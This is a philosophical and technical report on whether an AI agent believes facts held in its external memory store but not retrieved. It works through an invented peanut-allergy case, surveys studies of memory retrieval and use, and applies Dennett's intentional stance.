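# Does an AI agent believe what it has stored but not retrieved? Interpretivist, dispositionalist and representationalist answers

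## What it means for an agent to have stored something it has not retrieved

Many AI agents consist of a language model, a program that reads text and continues it, and ordinary software around the model. The software gives the model tools, such as a web browser, keeps notes for it, and calls it repeatedly in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The model and this software together make up a scaffolded agent. Such an agent may learn something in one conversation and need it weeks later in another. The model itself usually does not change in between, so the software saves a note and tries to retrieve it when it becomes relevant. Sometimes retrieval fails, and the agent acts as though it had never learned the information, although the note is still in its files.

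Does the agent believe what the sentence says? Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about people, who remember a great deal that they are not thinking of and sometimes fail to recall it when it matters. An engineer can often establish exactly what an agent's files contain and when a given sentence reached the model, which nobody can do with a person's memory. Even when all of those facts are known, it can remain unclear whether the agent believes the sentence.

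Suppose an agent runs errands for a woman named Mara, and one of its notes reads "Mara cannot eat peanuts."

### The parts of the agent

At each step, or call to the model, the model can take into account only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, distinguish a step from a turn, which is one exchange with the user or the environment and may contain many steps. The window holds the agent's instructions, the recent conversation, and the latest results from its tools. A new session starts without the contents of the last one unless something outside the window has preserved them (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, *Externalization in LLM Agents*, 2026).

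An agent's store is an external memory that it can search. Each item in the store, usually a sentence or a short note, is an entry. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a store that is a directory of files. The agent can create, read, update and delete these files, and they persist between sessions. A retriever is the program that searches the store and returns entries. The read policy is the set of rules or habits that determine when the agent searches and how many entries the retriever returns.

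The model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, also carry information. They may well carry the fact that satay sauce contains peanuts, but they carry nothing about Mara. Choosing a safe restaurant dish for Mara may therefore depend on both a general fact from the parameters and a particular fact from the store.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, gives an equation for how these parts produce an action. Without its time subscripts it reads:

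a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

Here a is the action, x the current input, M the whole contents of memory, R the operation that reads from memory, g the agent's goals, and π the model's way of choosing an action. M appears only inside R, so an entry can influence the action only if R returns it. Suppose someone deleted the peanut entry just before a step at which R would not have returned it, and no earlier step had copied it into the context window. The probabilities of the agent's possible actions at that step would be exactly the same. An unretrieved entry, then, is one that is in the store but not in the context window when it would matter.

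### The path of one entry

In March, Mara mentions that she cannot eat peanuts, and the agent writes an entry. Du recommends that developers filter out small talk, but a careless filter could discard Mara's remark too. An agent that relied on repeated summaries of its history could lose the remark more gradually. Du gives the example of a rare but important instruction that survives the first round of summarizing but is gone by the third. I will assume that Mara's agent recorded her remark correctly and that nothing later deletes or alters the entry.

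The software then indexes the entry so that a search can find it. Usually, a second program converts the sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Many systems add a keyword index and the labels just mentioned. The amount of text in each item also matters. If the software indexes whole conversations, a remark about peanuts is harder to match because most of the text around it is about other things. Single sentences are easier to match but lose their context.

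An agent retrieves nothing until it searches its memory, and agents differ in what triggers a search. Developers may write a fixed rule, such as searching at the start of every turn. They may instead give the model a search tool and let it decide when to call it, or train the model to learn a policy for using its memory. The search also needs a query, and Du observes that the agent's immediate input is often a poor one. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Mara's errands raise the same difficulty. Although "Can Mara eat peanuts?" shares almost all of its words with the entry, "Book a table for six near the theatre on Friday" shares none, and the entries closest to it may be about theatres and Fridays. Some systems first have the model rewrite a request into several queries, but this helps only if one of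 them concerns food or health.

The retriever then ranks the entries and returns the top few, often a fixed number k. The ranking need not depend on similarity alone. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town with 25 characters, the score combined relevance with recency and importance, so an entry could rank lower simply because it was old. An entry can also be left out because others fill the k places. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a trip-planning conversation in which the user stated five lasting constraints, and the agents saved some of them several times in different words. When the user later asked for the full list, the agents read from the store once, with a fixed limit of eight entries. In the runs where the list was incomplete, duplicates of some constraints took up places, and another constraint was not returned even though it was still in the store.

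What the retriever returns goes into the context window. Models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near either end, so an entry can reach the window and still have little effect. Du also reports that agents sometimes ignore retrieved records or use them inconsistently. In Khan and Lipizzi's test, every constraint that the search returned appeared in the final answer. But their user had asked for exactly those constraints, which is easier than an errand where the agent has to notice for itself that an allergy matters.

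When an agent's search misses a stored entry, the only sign in its behaviour is usually a worse choice. There is no error message, and the agent cannot report the oversight because, from within the context window, a missed entry looks the same as one that never existed. Du calls this condition "memory blindness".

### Having beliefs at all, and having this one

The question here is whether a system that can have beliefs believes a particular content. Someone may object that a scaffolded agent has no beliefs at all, and therefore none about peanuts, but whether such systems can have beliefs is a separate question.

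*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) reviews the main philosophical theories of belief and concludes that most of them allow agents like those in the simulated town to have beliefs. It acknowledges that some theories require a capacity for conscious experience, and that others define belief as whatever plays a certain role in human psychology as science describes it, which a very differently built system may not do. Readers who hold such a theory can take what follows conditionally: if an agent with perfectly reliable retrieval would believe that Mara cannot eat peanuts, what should we say about an agent whose retrieval sometimes fails?

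Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that the best candidate for an agent's believing a particular thing is its having a sentence with that content in its memory, and they add that having the sentence gives the agent the right dispositions to speak and act. This is plausible where retrieval works well. But the agents in the town, as they describe, use only a selection of their memories, because the full record is too long to use at once. A stored sentence can therefore have no effect on an occasion when it is relevant, and their proposal does not settle how often that may happen before the sentence stops being a belief.

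The vocabulary of computer science does not settle whether an agent believes what it has stored but not retrieved, either. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and asks how the agent could revise them. Du compares all of memory to a "belief state", a technical term for the summary of past observations that a decision-maker uses in place of facts it cannot observe. In that sense, the belief state includes everything in the store, even what the agent never retrieves. This convention is useful for designing systems, but it leaves open whether the agent believes each stored sentence in the ordinary sense.

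### Standing and occurrent belief

Most of what a person believes is not in her thoughts at any given moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote and last substantially revised in 2023, has the example of Harry, who thinks that plaid ties are hideous. Only rarely does the thought come to the front of his mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, one that he has while not thinking of it. (Many philosophers call this a "dispositional" belief, but a person can accept the distinction without accepting the theory called dispositionalism.)

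A familiar picture of human memory looks much like the design of an agent. On this picture, a person has a standing belief when a representation of its content is in storage, and an occurrent belief when she retrieves that representation to reason with. If the same applied to agents, an entry in the store would be a standing belief, and the same entry in the context window would be an occurrent one. Mara's agent would then believe every day of the year that she cannot eat peanuts, and its failed searches would only be lapses of recall.

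We have no reason to deny that the agent believes a stored entry just because the entry is out of the window while the agent is renewing Mara's library card. Harry likewise keeps his opinion of plaid ties while he is thinking about lunch. The harder cases are those in which the content is relevant and still does not come up. A standing belief is a readiness, and a claim of readiness is true only if there are conditions under which the thing would happen. The Stanford entry compares the claim that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which is true of her while she is asleep provided that there are conditions in which she would actually do so. The comparison does not settle how wide those conditions must be. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some of people's standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different prompts bring them to mind to different degrees. So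 uneven access does not by itself rule out belief, but a stored sentence that almost no occasion could bring up would be a poor candidate for one.

Engineers freely call stored notes "knowledge". Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to its coding agent, describes files of instructions and notes that "carry knowledge across sessions". Most philosophers, however, treat knowledge of a fact as a true belief that meets some further condition, such as justification. If the agent knew in that sense that Mara cannot eat peanuts, it would therefore believe it. To avoid assuming the answer, this report uses "knowledge" to mean only true stored content until it discusses the difference between having a belief and being able to look something up.

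### The peanut case

Mara's case is invented, and so are its numbers, which are round to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of how often real agents fail to retrieve what they have stored, which researchers have measured separately.

Whenever anyone asks the agent directly whether Mara can eat peanuts, it answers correctly. It also runs 100 errands on which the fact matters, such as buying snacks, ordering lunches and booking restaurants. On 80 of them, the retriever returns the entry and the agent always chooses safely. On the other 20, the retriever does not return the entry, so the agent chooses without regard to peanuts and happens to choose safely half the time.

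| | Errands | Safe choices | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry retrieved | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Entry not retrieved | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Someone who watched only the choices would see the agent choose safely nine times in ten. Someone who also read the retrieval log would see that the entry contributed to 80 of the 90 safe choices and that the other 10 were luck. If an agent without the entry also chose safely by luck on half of all these errands, it would make about 50 safe choices, so the entry raises the number from about 50 to 90.

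The case has two versions with the same totals. In the scattered version, the 20 misses follow no pattern, so nobody could predict which errand will go wrong. In the patterned version, all 20 misses are restaurant bookings, so someone who had noticed this would know to check only those.

### Three views of belief

Interpretivists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that to believe something is to behave in a way that is best interpreted as believing it. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as someone who believes it would. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to behave. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role.

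In a person who reliably remembers a friend's allergy, these conditions normally occur together, so the choice of theory makes little difference to whether we say she believes her friend has it. In Mara's agent, they do not always occur together. The sentence is in the store on all 100 errands, but the agent acts on the fact, as one would expect of a believer, on only 80. Storage alone does not settle the question for a representationalist, because on that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a representation must be ready for use in the reasoning to which it is relevant. A representationalist therefore also has to say how reliable the retrieval must be, and whether it matters that the failures all fall in one kind of errand.

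## How often agents use what they have stored

Researchers usually test how often real agents use what they have stored by planting a fact in an early conversation and later setting a task that depends on it. Their results range from perfect use to almost none, largely because the tasks are very different.

A stored entry can fail to affect an action because the retriever never returns it, or because the model receives it but doesn't use it. An agent may also report a fact correctly when asked but act at another time as though it had never learned it. This mismatch can result from either a missed retrieval or an ignored entry, and researchers can detect it only by testing the same fact both ways. Most of the studies discussed here, including the main study of each failure, are preprints from 2026.

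### Entries that never reach the model

Khan and Lipizzi used a six-turn trip-planning conversation. The user stated all five constraints in the first three turns, but the agent could see only the last four messages, so those turns had left the window by the time the user asked for the full list. They ran it five times with each of four OpenAI models (gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5 and gpt-5.5). Without a store or any special instructions, the agents recalled none of the constraints in any run, and warning them that older messages would disappear made no difference. Agents told to restate every constraint in each reply recalled all five without a store, because the list never left the window. With a store, each model recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five constraints on average.

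Across the 20 runs with a store, the agents failed to recall 18 of 100 constraints (five per run), although all 244 entries they had written were still in the store. Khan and Lipizzi traced every miss to the read policy, because the agent searched only once and duplicates took up some of the eight results. The misses occurred only in runs whose stores had grown to between 11 and 17 entries, not in those with ten or fewer.

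They then tested this explanation by changing only how the software saved entries. It now skipped a save if the store already held a very similar sentence. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and 18 of the 20 runs were perfect. In one of the other two, the agent had never tried to save the missing constraint. In the other, the check missed reworded duplicates, which again took up so many of the eight places that a constraint was left out. So whether an agent recalled, for example, that its user was vegetarian could depend on how many copies of another constraint it had saved.

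This was one small task, and Khan developed the software that served as the store. The agents' instructions also told them to search whenever the user asked for earlier information, so the results don't show how often they would have searched unprompted. When Khan and Lipizzi later repeated the whole experiment, the results with the duplicate check held up for three of the four models. gpt-5-nano's score fell because in some runs it saved facts but never searched for them.

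When Mara gives her agent an errand, she rarely asks it to list what it knows about her. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) paired each of 125 facts with a direct question about it and with a harder request, which never mentions the fact but whose right answer depends on it. One user has a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the stored remark nor the request mentions almonds. The researchers placed each fact in a long history of conversations, with 38 more sessions after it. GPT-5-mini then answered using whatever each of six memory systems retrieved.

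When asked directly, the systems recalled between 76% and 100% of the facts, depending on the system and the embedding model. On the indirect requests, the fact reached the context window in only 0.8% to 12.0% of cases, and at most 14.4% of the answers took it into account. When the researchers put the fact into the window themselves, GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the same requests correctly, so the model could usually connect macarons to the allergy when it had the note. Even a system that could take up to fifteen search steps stayed in the same low range.

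A few answers were right by luck. One system had the fact in its context window for 7.2% of the requests but gave a suitable answer to 14.4%, presumably because some answers include a warning or safe suggestion that would suit any reader. Mara's agent likewise chooses safely on ten errands without the entry.

The low figures come from tasks selected to be hard for an ordinary retriever, so they don't estimate how often retrieval fails in everyday use. Li and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 in which the fact and the request were obviously similar in wording or meaning. Their filter would remove a request like "Find Mara a snack without peanuts" but keep one like "Book a table for six near the theatre on Friday". The experiment does show that the same store can be almost perfectly reliable for one kind of request and almost useless for another.

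The search method also matters. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations and varied both what the store contained and how the system searched it. When the store held unedited excerpts from the conversations, a keyword search failed to supply enough information for 35.3% of the questions. Searching the same excerpts with both keywords and embeddings, and having a second model pick the best results, cut this to 11.4%. Across all nine combinations of store and search method, the failure rate ranged from 11% to 46%, although these failures include questions for which the stored text lacked the necessary detail.

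A retriever can also return something on the right subject but leave out the part that matters. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of Amara, who writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system returned a note that she does so "only during certain visits to places", and the model could not tell whether a beach resort counted. In a case from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol. All four memory systems tested had stored the objection. One returned the old reminder without the objection, two returned other events, and only the fourth, a file-based memory, showed the agent that the user had objected.

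### Entries that reach the model and go unused

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) studied what agents do with facts already in the context window. Their agents used tools to carry out tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree on a partial refund with the agent in one session but tell it not to pay yet, renegotiate the amount in a later session, and later still ask for the refund without repeating the figure. To succeed, the agent had to enter the latest amount in a tool call. Agents with no memory never succeeded at such tasks in the pilot study, so a correct amount had to come from memory.

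The pilot used gpt-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. When the agent searched its store by embedding, the latest value reached the context window in 55 test sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the share of sessions in which it did not, 25 out of 55 or 0.45, the Ignore Rate. The rate was 0.53 in an earlier version of the pilot, which used a simpler keyword search.

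"Ignore" covers several kinds of behaviour here. The search often returned the old and new amounts together without dates to tell them apart, and in the transcripts the agent averaged the two, asked the user, or picked the old one. The scoring program also undercounted use, because it looked for the exact value in the tool call. A person who checked 100 sessions by hand disagreed with the program on seven, judging in each that the agent had used the value. Mishra and Mishra therefore treat their rates of ignoring as upper bounds.

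Much of the trouble seems to come from conflicts between old and new values. In a larger experiment with three models, agents that rewrote a summary after every session, and so tended to keep only the latest value, succeeded in 80% to 100% of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. Agents that searched by embedding succeeded in 30% to 95%. Mara's agent has a single peanut entry that nobody has revised, so a rate of 0.45 is probably too pessimistic for it. However, agents also had trouble with tasks that required several facts at once. In these, gpt-4.1-mini left out at least one fact in up to half of the sessions, even with a complete transcript of the earlier sessions in front of it. An errand that has to satisfy a budget, a location and an allergy is more like these tasks.

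An agent may also have a reason not to act on what it has retrieved. In a small additional test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full transcript and quoted the renegotiated refund correctly, but sometimes declined to pay it. It pointed out that the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. A score based on completed refunds counts this as a failure, though many employers would want a human clerk to do the same.

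Other researchers have found much lower rates of unused facts. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model received at least one relevant entry but still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8% of all questions. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a similar result for FLAN-T5-large, a much weaker model, over 300 queries. The model received the necessary fact but still answered wrongly on 12.7% of them, and it did not receive the fact at all on 52.7%.

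These percentages are hard to compare because when a system retrieves badly, its model receives few facts that it could fail to use. A fairer comparison is how often the model failed to use a fact when it was available. The figure for Yuan and colleagues in the table below is calculated from their published results and excludes questions on which retrieval failed.

| Study | Model | Task | Fact available but not used correctly |
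|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Lipizzi | Four GPT-5-class models | List the user's constraints on request | 0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Answer questions about past conversations | About 6–10% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Handle a request that depends on an unmentioned fact | 16% |
| *What Should an Agent Remember?* | FLAN-T5-large | Answer questions from memory | About 25–29% |
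| Mishra and Mishra | gpt-4.1-mini | Enter the latest value of a revised fact in a tool call | At most 45% |

The models differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of the task. But two rows cover the same model, GPT-5-mini, which did worse when it had to notice for itself that a fact was relevant than when someone asked about the fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored information can mislead agents, notes that even when a retrieved memory is relevant, the model also has to decide whether it is a firm constraint, a mild preference or something that no longer applies.

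### Facts that an agent can report but does not act on

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni 2026) opens with an example very close to Mara's case. A user asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy, and the chatbot's memory system records the allergy. Later the user asks for a Thai dish, and the chatbot recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

To measure how common this is, they gave 16 systems two tests on each of 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 fictional users. ("Preference" here includes medical conditions and emotional troubles.) The Know test is a plain question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test is a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. The tests were run in separate sessions so that answering one could not prompt the other. Another model, GPT-5, judged the results. For the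 Act test, it compared the system's response with one from the same model without any memory, and passed the response only if it seemed to take the preference into account in a way that the other did not. A picnic that was suitable by chance would normally fail, so in this respect the Act test is stricter than counting Mara's safe meals.

Feng and colleagues then calculated a utilization rate, the share of preferences passing the Know test that also passed the Act test. When GPT-4o-mini had the user's whole history in its context window, its rate was 16.3%. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, the rate rose to 54.6%. GPT-4o-mini evidently made better use of a short retrieved note than of a long transcript containing the same information. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its window, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences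 it could report.

The rate also depended on the subject and on how the user had expressed the preference. The tests closest to Mara's case involved health conditions that users stated outright. In these, Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini passed 96.9% of the Know tests and acted on 58.0% of the conditions it could report. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 87.5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that health information has the lowest utilization rates, but their detailed results support this only for GPT-4o and most of the systems built on GPT-4o-mini. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's average rate across the three ways of expressing a preference was higher for health than for any of the other four categories.

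To find out why agents failed to act on what they could report, Feng and colleagues repeated the Act test on all 722 such failures by Mem0. They first gave the model the part of the original conversation that contained the preference. If the answer now passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval. If it still failed, they gave the model a plain statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." They attributed the original failure to comprehension if the answer then passed, and to application if it did not.

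| How the user expressed the preference | Failures | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Mara stated her restriction outright, and nearly half of the failures involving such preferences were attributed to retrieval. But the method infers the cause of a failure from what repaired the answer. Putting the original conversation into the prompt may repair an answer by making the preference more prominent than it was among the retrieved notes, so in some of these failures the agent may have retrieved the preference and ignored it.

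Researchers disagree about which cause is more common. When agents in the macaron experiment could report a fact but failed to apply it, the reason was almost always that the retriever had not returned it. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of systems that play a character over many conversations, reports the opposite pattern. Its best memory system scored 20.1 percentage points higher on direct questions about facts than on using the same facts in a situation. In an audited sample of 100 failures, the fact was missing from the model's input in 36 and present but unused in 64. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues deliberately kept only requests that are hard for a retriever to match with the fact.

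### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose an engineer tests Mara's agent and finds that it retrieves the peanut entry on 80 of 100 relevant errands. This result fits both the scattered and the patterned version of the case. To tell them apart, she would have to sort the errands by kind and count the misses in each. If 25 of the errands were restaurant bookings, about five of the 20 misses should be among them in the scattered version, and all 20 in the patterned version. Even three bookings in a row can be informative, because if each errand independently had a 20% chance of a miss, the agent would miss the entry on all three less than 1% of the time.

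In Khan and Lipizzi's test, gpt-5.5 recalled five, five, four, three and three constraints in five runs of the same conversation. In the logs, misses occurred only when the store held more than the eight entries a search could return. An observer who recorded the kind of task but not the size of the store would have thought the misses were random, because the task was the same in every run.

The averages in the larger studies also don't show how consistently an agent uses any one entry. Li and colleagues tested each fact with a single indirect request, and Feng and colleagues wrote a single Act test for each preference. A utilization rate of 54.6% could mean either that an agent would act on each preference about half the time or that it would always act on about half of the preferences and never on the rest. Mara's case concerns one entry over 100 different errands, and neither experiment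 tested an entry that way.

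## How Dennett's intentional stance attributes beliefs

Someone predicting what Mara's agent will do on its next errand could reason about its hardware, its software, or what it wants and believes. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on the observation that reasoning about wants and beliefs often works, even when the observer knows nothing about the system's inner workings.

### Three ways of predicting a system

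Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls strategies for predicting what a thing will do stances. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. This is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the observer then has to return to the physical stance.

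An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

An observer could take any of these stances towards Mara's agent. A physicist with unlimited time could predict its next order from the electrical states of the chips it runs on. An engineer might reason that the retriever returns eight entries and that eight others will outrank the one about peanuts, so the model will choose without it. Mara's sister, who doesn't know what a retriever is, would say that the agent wants Mara to eat safely and believes she cannot eat peanuts, so it will not order satay.

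To decide which beliefs to attribute, the sister can follow Dennett's rule and attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People do not come to believe everything they could have noticed. Dennett, for example, does not usually know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, because it does not interest him. But when a fact matters to someone, exposure to it is normally enough for belief, which is why we doubt a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he did not know it was loaded. Mara told her agent about peanuts in March, and the fact matters to its errands, so by this rule the agent believes what she said. The rule does not mention storage. Dennett admits that it attributes somewhat too many beliefs, because people forget even important things.

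On this theory, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively. It believes a proposition, p, if "p occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation" of it. Mara's agent therefore believes that she cannot eat peanuts if the best interpretation of everything it does includes that belief.

Dennett insists that although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee each motion of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other motions, or another broker's call, would have affected the market in the same way. Similarly, an engineer with complete logs of Mara's agent might explain why it ordered lentil soup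 on Monday and plain rice on Thursday without noticing what the two orders have in common.

Dennett argues that Martians who did not see people as believers would be missing something real. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for readers interested in AI safety, concludes from the same example that whether a system has intentions depends partly on the observer's ability to model it. Dennett concedes that he has sometimes invited that reading, but he rejects it.

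### Beliefs that match no stored item

If belief depends on prediction, a system can believe something without storing any sentence that expresses it. Dennett's best-known example is a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that Dennett's example program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out early. The habit resulted from how its other rules and calculations interacted.

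In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses the same phrase about a person, as an example of the quirks an interpreter may find in someone's thinking. He adds that a mind can follow a rule of thought without representing it explicitly, just as a bird's wings conform to aerodynamic principles that are represented nowhere in the bird.

Dennett thinks language makes people too inclined to identify beliefs with sentences, as someone might identify the belief of Mara's agent with its written entry. Speaking forces people to be more precise than they were before they spoke, and the resulting sentences then look like copies of something in the head. He grants that people sometimes come to hold that a particular worded sentence is true, but he regards these as special cases that may be a poor guide to belief in general.

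Dennett also holds that an internal item is a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour. The peanut entry has such a role because it guides 80 errands. A sentence that no search could ever return would have no such role, so it would represent nothing for the agent, even if a human could easily open the file and read it.

### Real patterns with errors in them

Mara's agent behaves like a believer most of the time, and an interpretivist has to say whether that is enough for belief. Dennett approaches this question with an example in which a program prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row was meant to alternate ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that each frame would show five black bars. The program also added random errors, at rates that ranged from 1% to 50% across the frames. The bars are obvious in some frames, blurred in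 others, and invisible at 50%.

Dennett judges whether the bars are really there by how much information someone would need to send the frame to another person. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the frame has few errors, the sender can use a much shorter message that describes the bars (ten black, ten white and so on) and lists the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Errors lengthen the description, but the pattern remains real as long as describing the data in terms of it takes fewer bits than the copy.

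Very different processes can produce the same bars. In a second set of frames, the program scattered black dots around five centres rather than starting with clean stripes. It then repeatedly picked small groups of dots and changed each group to its majority colour, until fairly sharp edges appeared. Dennett uses this against Jerry Fodor, who argued that beliefs are sentences in a language of the brain and that behaviour is untidy because something interferes with an orderly process underneath. Dennett replies that behaviour may be orderly without any such process.

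Mara's agent resembles the first set of frames because it stores an intact sentence that its search sometimes misses. Suppose its developers deleted the sentence and trained the model until it answered the same questions and again chose safely on 90 of the 100 errands. That agent would be more like the second set. An interpretivist would attribute the same belief to both agents.

### The peanut case in bits

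The calculation below illustrates Dennett's criterion but is not his own. Suppose one person knows whether the agent chose safely on each of the 100 errands and wants to send that record to someone who has only the list of errands. They agree beforehand on an interpretation of the agent, which assigns a probability to each outcome. With an ideal code, an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a more likely outcome takes less, and a less likely one takes more.

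The interpretation "ignorant, safe half the time by chance" assigns every outcome a probability of one half. The record then takes 100 × 1 = 100 bits, no fewer than a plain list.

On the interpretation "believes it, with random lapses", a safe choice has a probability of 0.9 and costs about 0.152 bits. An unsafe one has a probability of 0.1 and costs about 3.322 bits. The agent made 90 safe choices and 10 unsafe ones:

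90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 13.7 + 33.2 ≈ 47 bits

Attributing the belief therefore cuts the record by more than half, even though the agent's choice is unsafe on one errand in ten.

The record can be even shorter in the patterned version. Suppose that exactly 20 of the errands are restaurant bookings and that the retriever misses the entry on all of them. If we interpret the agent as believing the entry but not applying it to bookings, the other 80 choices are certain to be safe, so recording them takes no bits. Each booking is a coin toss and takes one bit. The record therefore takes 20 bits, plus the bits needed to state the exception for bookings.

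| Interpretation | Scattered misses | Patterned misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, safe half the time by chance | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Believes it, with random lapses | About 47 bits | About 47 bits |
| Believes it but does not bring it to bear on bookings | Does not fit | 20 bits plus the clause |

The clause is worth including if it takes fewer than about 27 bits. If both people already sort errands into 16 kinds, picking out one kind takes only 4 bits, though they must also agree on what the clause means for that kind. The sender states the clause only once, so it saves more bits as the record grows. For 1,000 errands at the same rates, one belief interpretation would take about 469 bits and the other about 200 bits plus the clause.

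In the scattered version the clause is wrong, because about eight of the ten unsafe choices would occur outside bookings. Someone with the retrieval log could instead list the 20 errands on which the search failed. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways of choosing 20 errands from 100, so the list would take about 69 bits, and recording the outcomes of those errands would take another 20. The log explains each failure, but summarizing the choices this way takes 89 bits, nearly twice as many as saying that the agent believes the fact and sometimes lapses.

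"Chooses safely nine times in ten" also gives 47 bits for the 100 choices, so the arithmetic for those choices doesn't depend on attributing a belief. But if we attribute the belief, we can also predict that the agent will say no when someone asks whether Mara can eat peanuts. With assumptions about the agent's other beliefs and desires, we can predict that it will order differently for a friend who can eat them, and that it will change its habits if Mara reports that her doctor was mistaken. We could predict none of this from a bare success rate. If these predictions failed, the case for calling the pattern a belief would be much weaker.

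Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and budgets for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call Brown's pattern real and Jones's an illusion. In the patterned version, Jones would say that the agent, though a little unreliable, believes Mara cannot eat peanuts, and Brown would add the clause about bookings. Dennett says the choice between such descriptions depends partly on how dangerous the errors are. Jones's description is good enough for most conversations about the agent, but Mara would want Brown's before letting the agent book her a table.

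### Explaining the lapses

Lapses pose a problem for the interpreter. If the agent is rational, wants Mara to eat safely and believes she cannot eat peanuts, it should not book her a table at a satay restaurant without warning the kitchen. When it does, the interpreter has to revise at least one of those assumptions. Dennett says that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. He deliberately leaves the hard cases for another occasion, but his principles still rule out some revisions.

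An interpreter can reasonably call the agent ignorant if nobody told it about the peanuts, or if the save failed and the agent has shown no sign of the information since. But ignorance explains the 20 misses poorly, because the interpreter would have to say that the agent lost the belief before each miss and regained it afterwards, although nobody had told it anything new. Dennett expects beliefs to come from experience or reasoning, and the agent would have regained this one through neither.

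Forgetting is more plausible, but it can mean either losing a fact completely and having to learn it again, or having it slip one's mind until a hint brings it back. If the agent chose safely until June, never did better than chance afterwards, and could no longer answer direct questions, we could say that it had forgotten completely and that its belief had ended. In the peanut case, the agent answers a direct question correctly even after a miss, so the fact has only slipped its mind. We ordinarily say this of people who still believe the fact.

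An interpreter may also switch to the design stance and say that other entries filled the search results. Dennett notes that fatigue, malfunction and imperfect design produce behaviour that the intentional strategy cannot describe, much as a wiring diagram cannot describe an amplifier that has partly melted. The switch makes sense when there is evidence of a mechanism and when the alternative is to invent more and more beliefs. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman did not believe a gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil.

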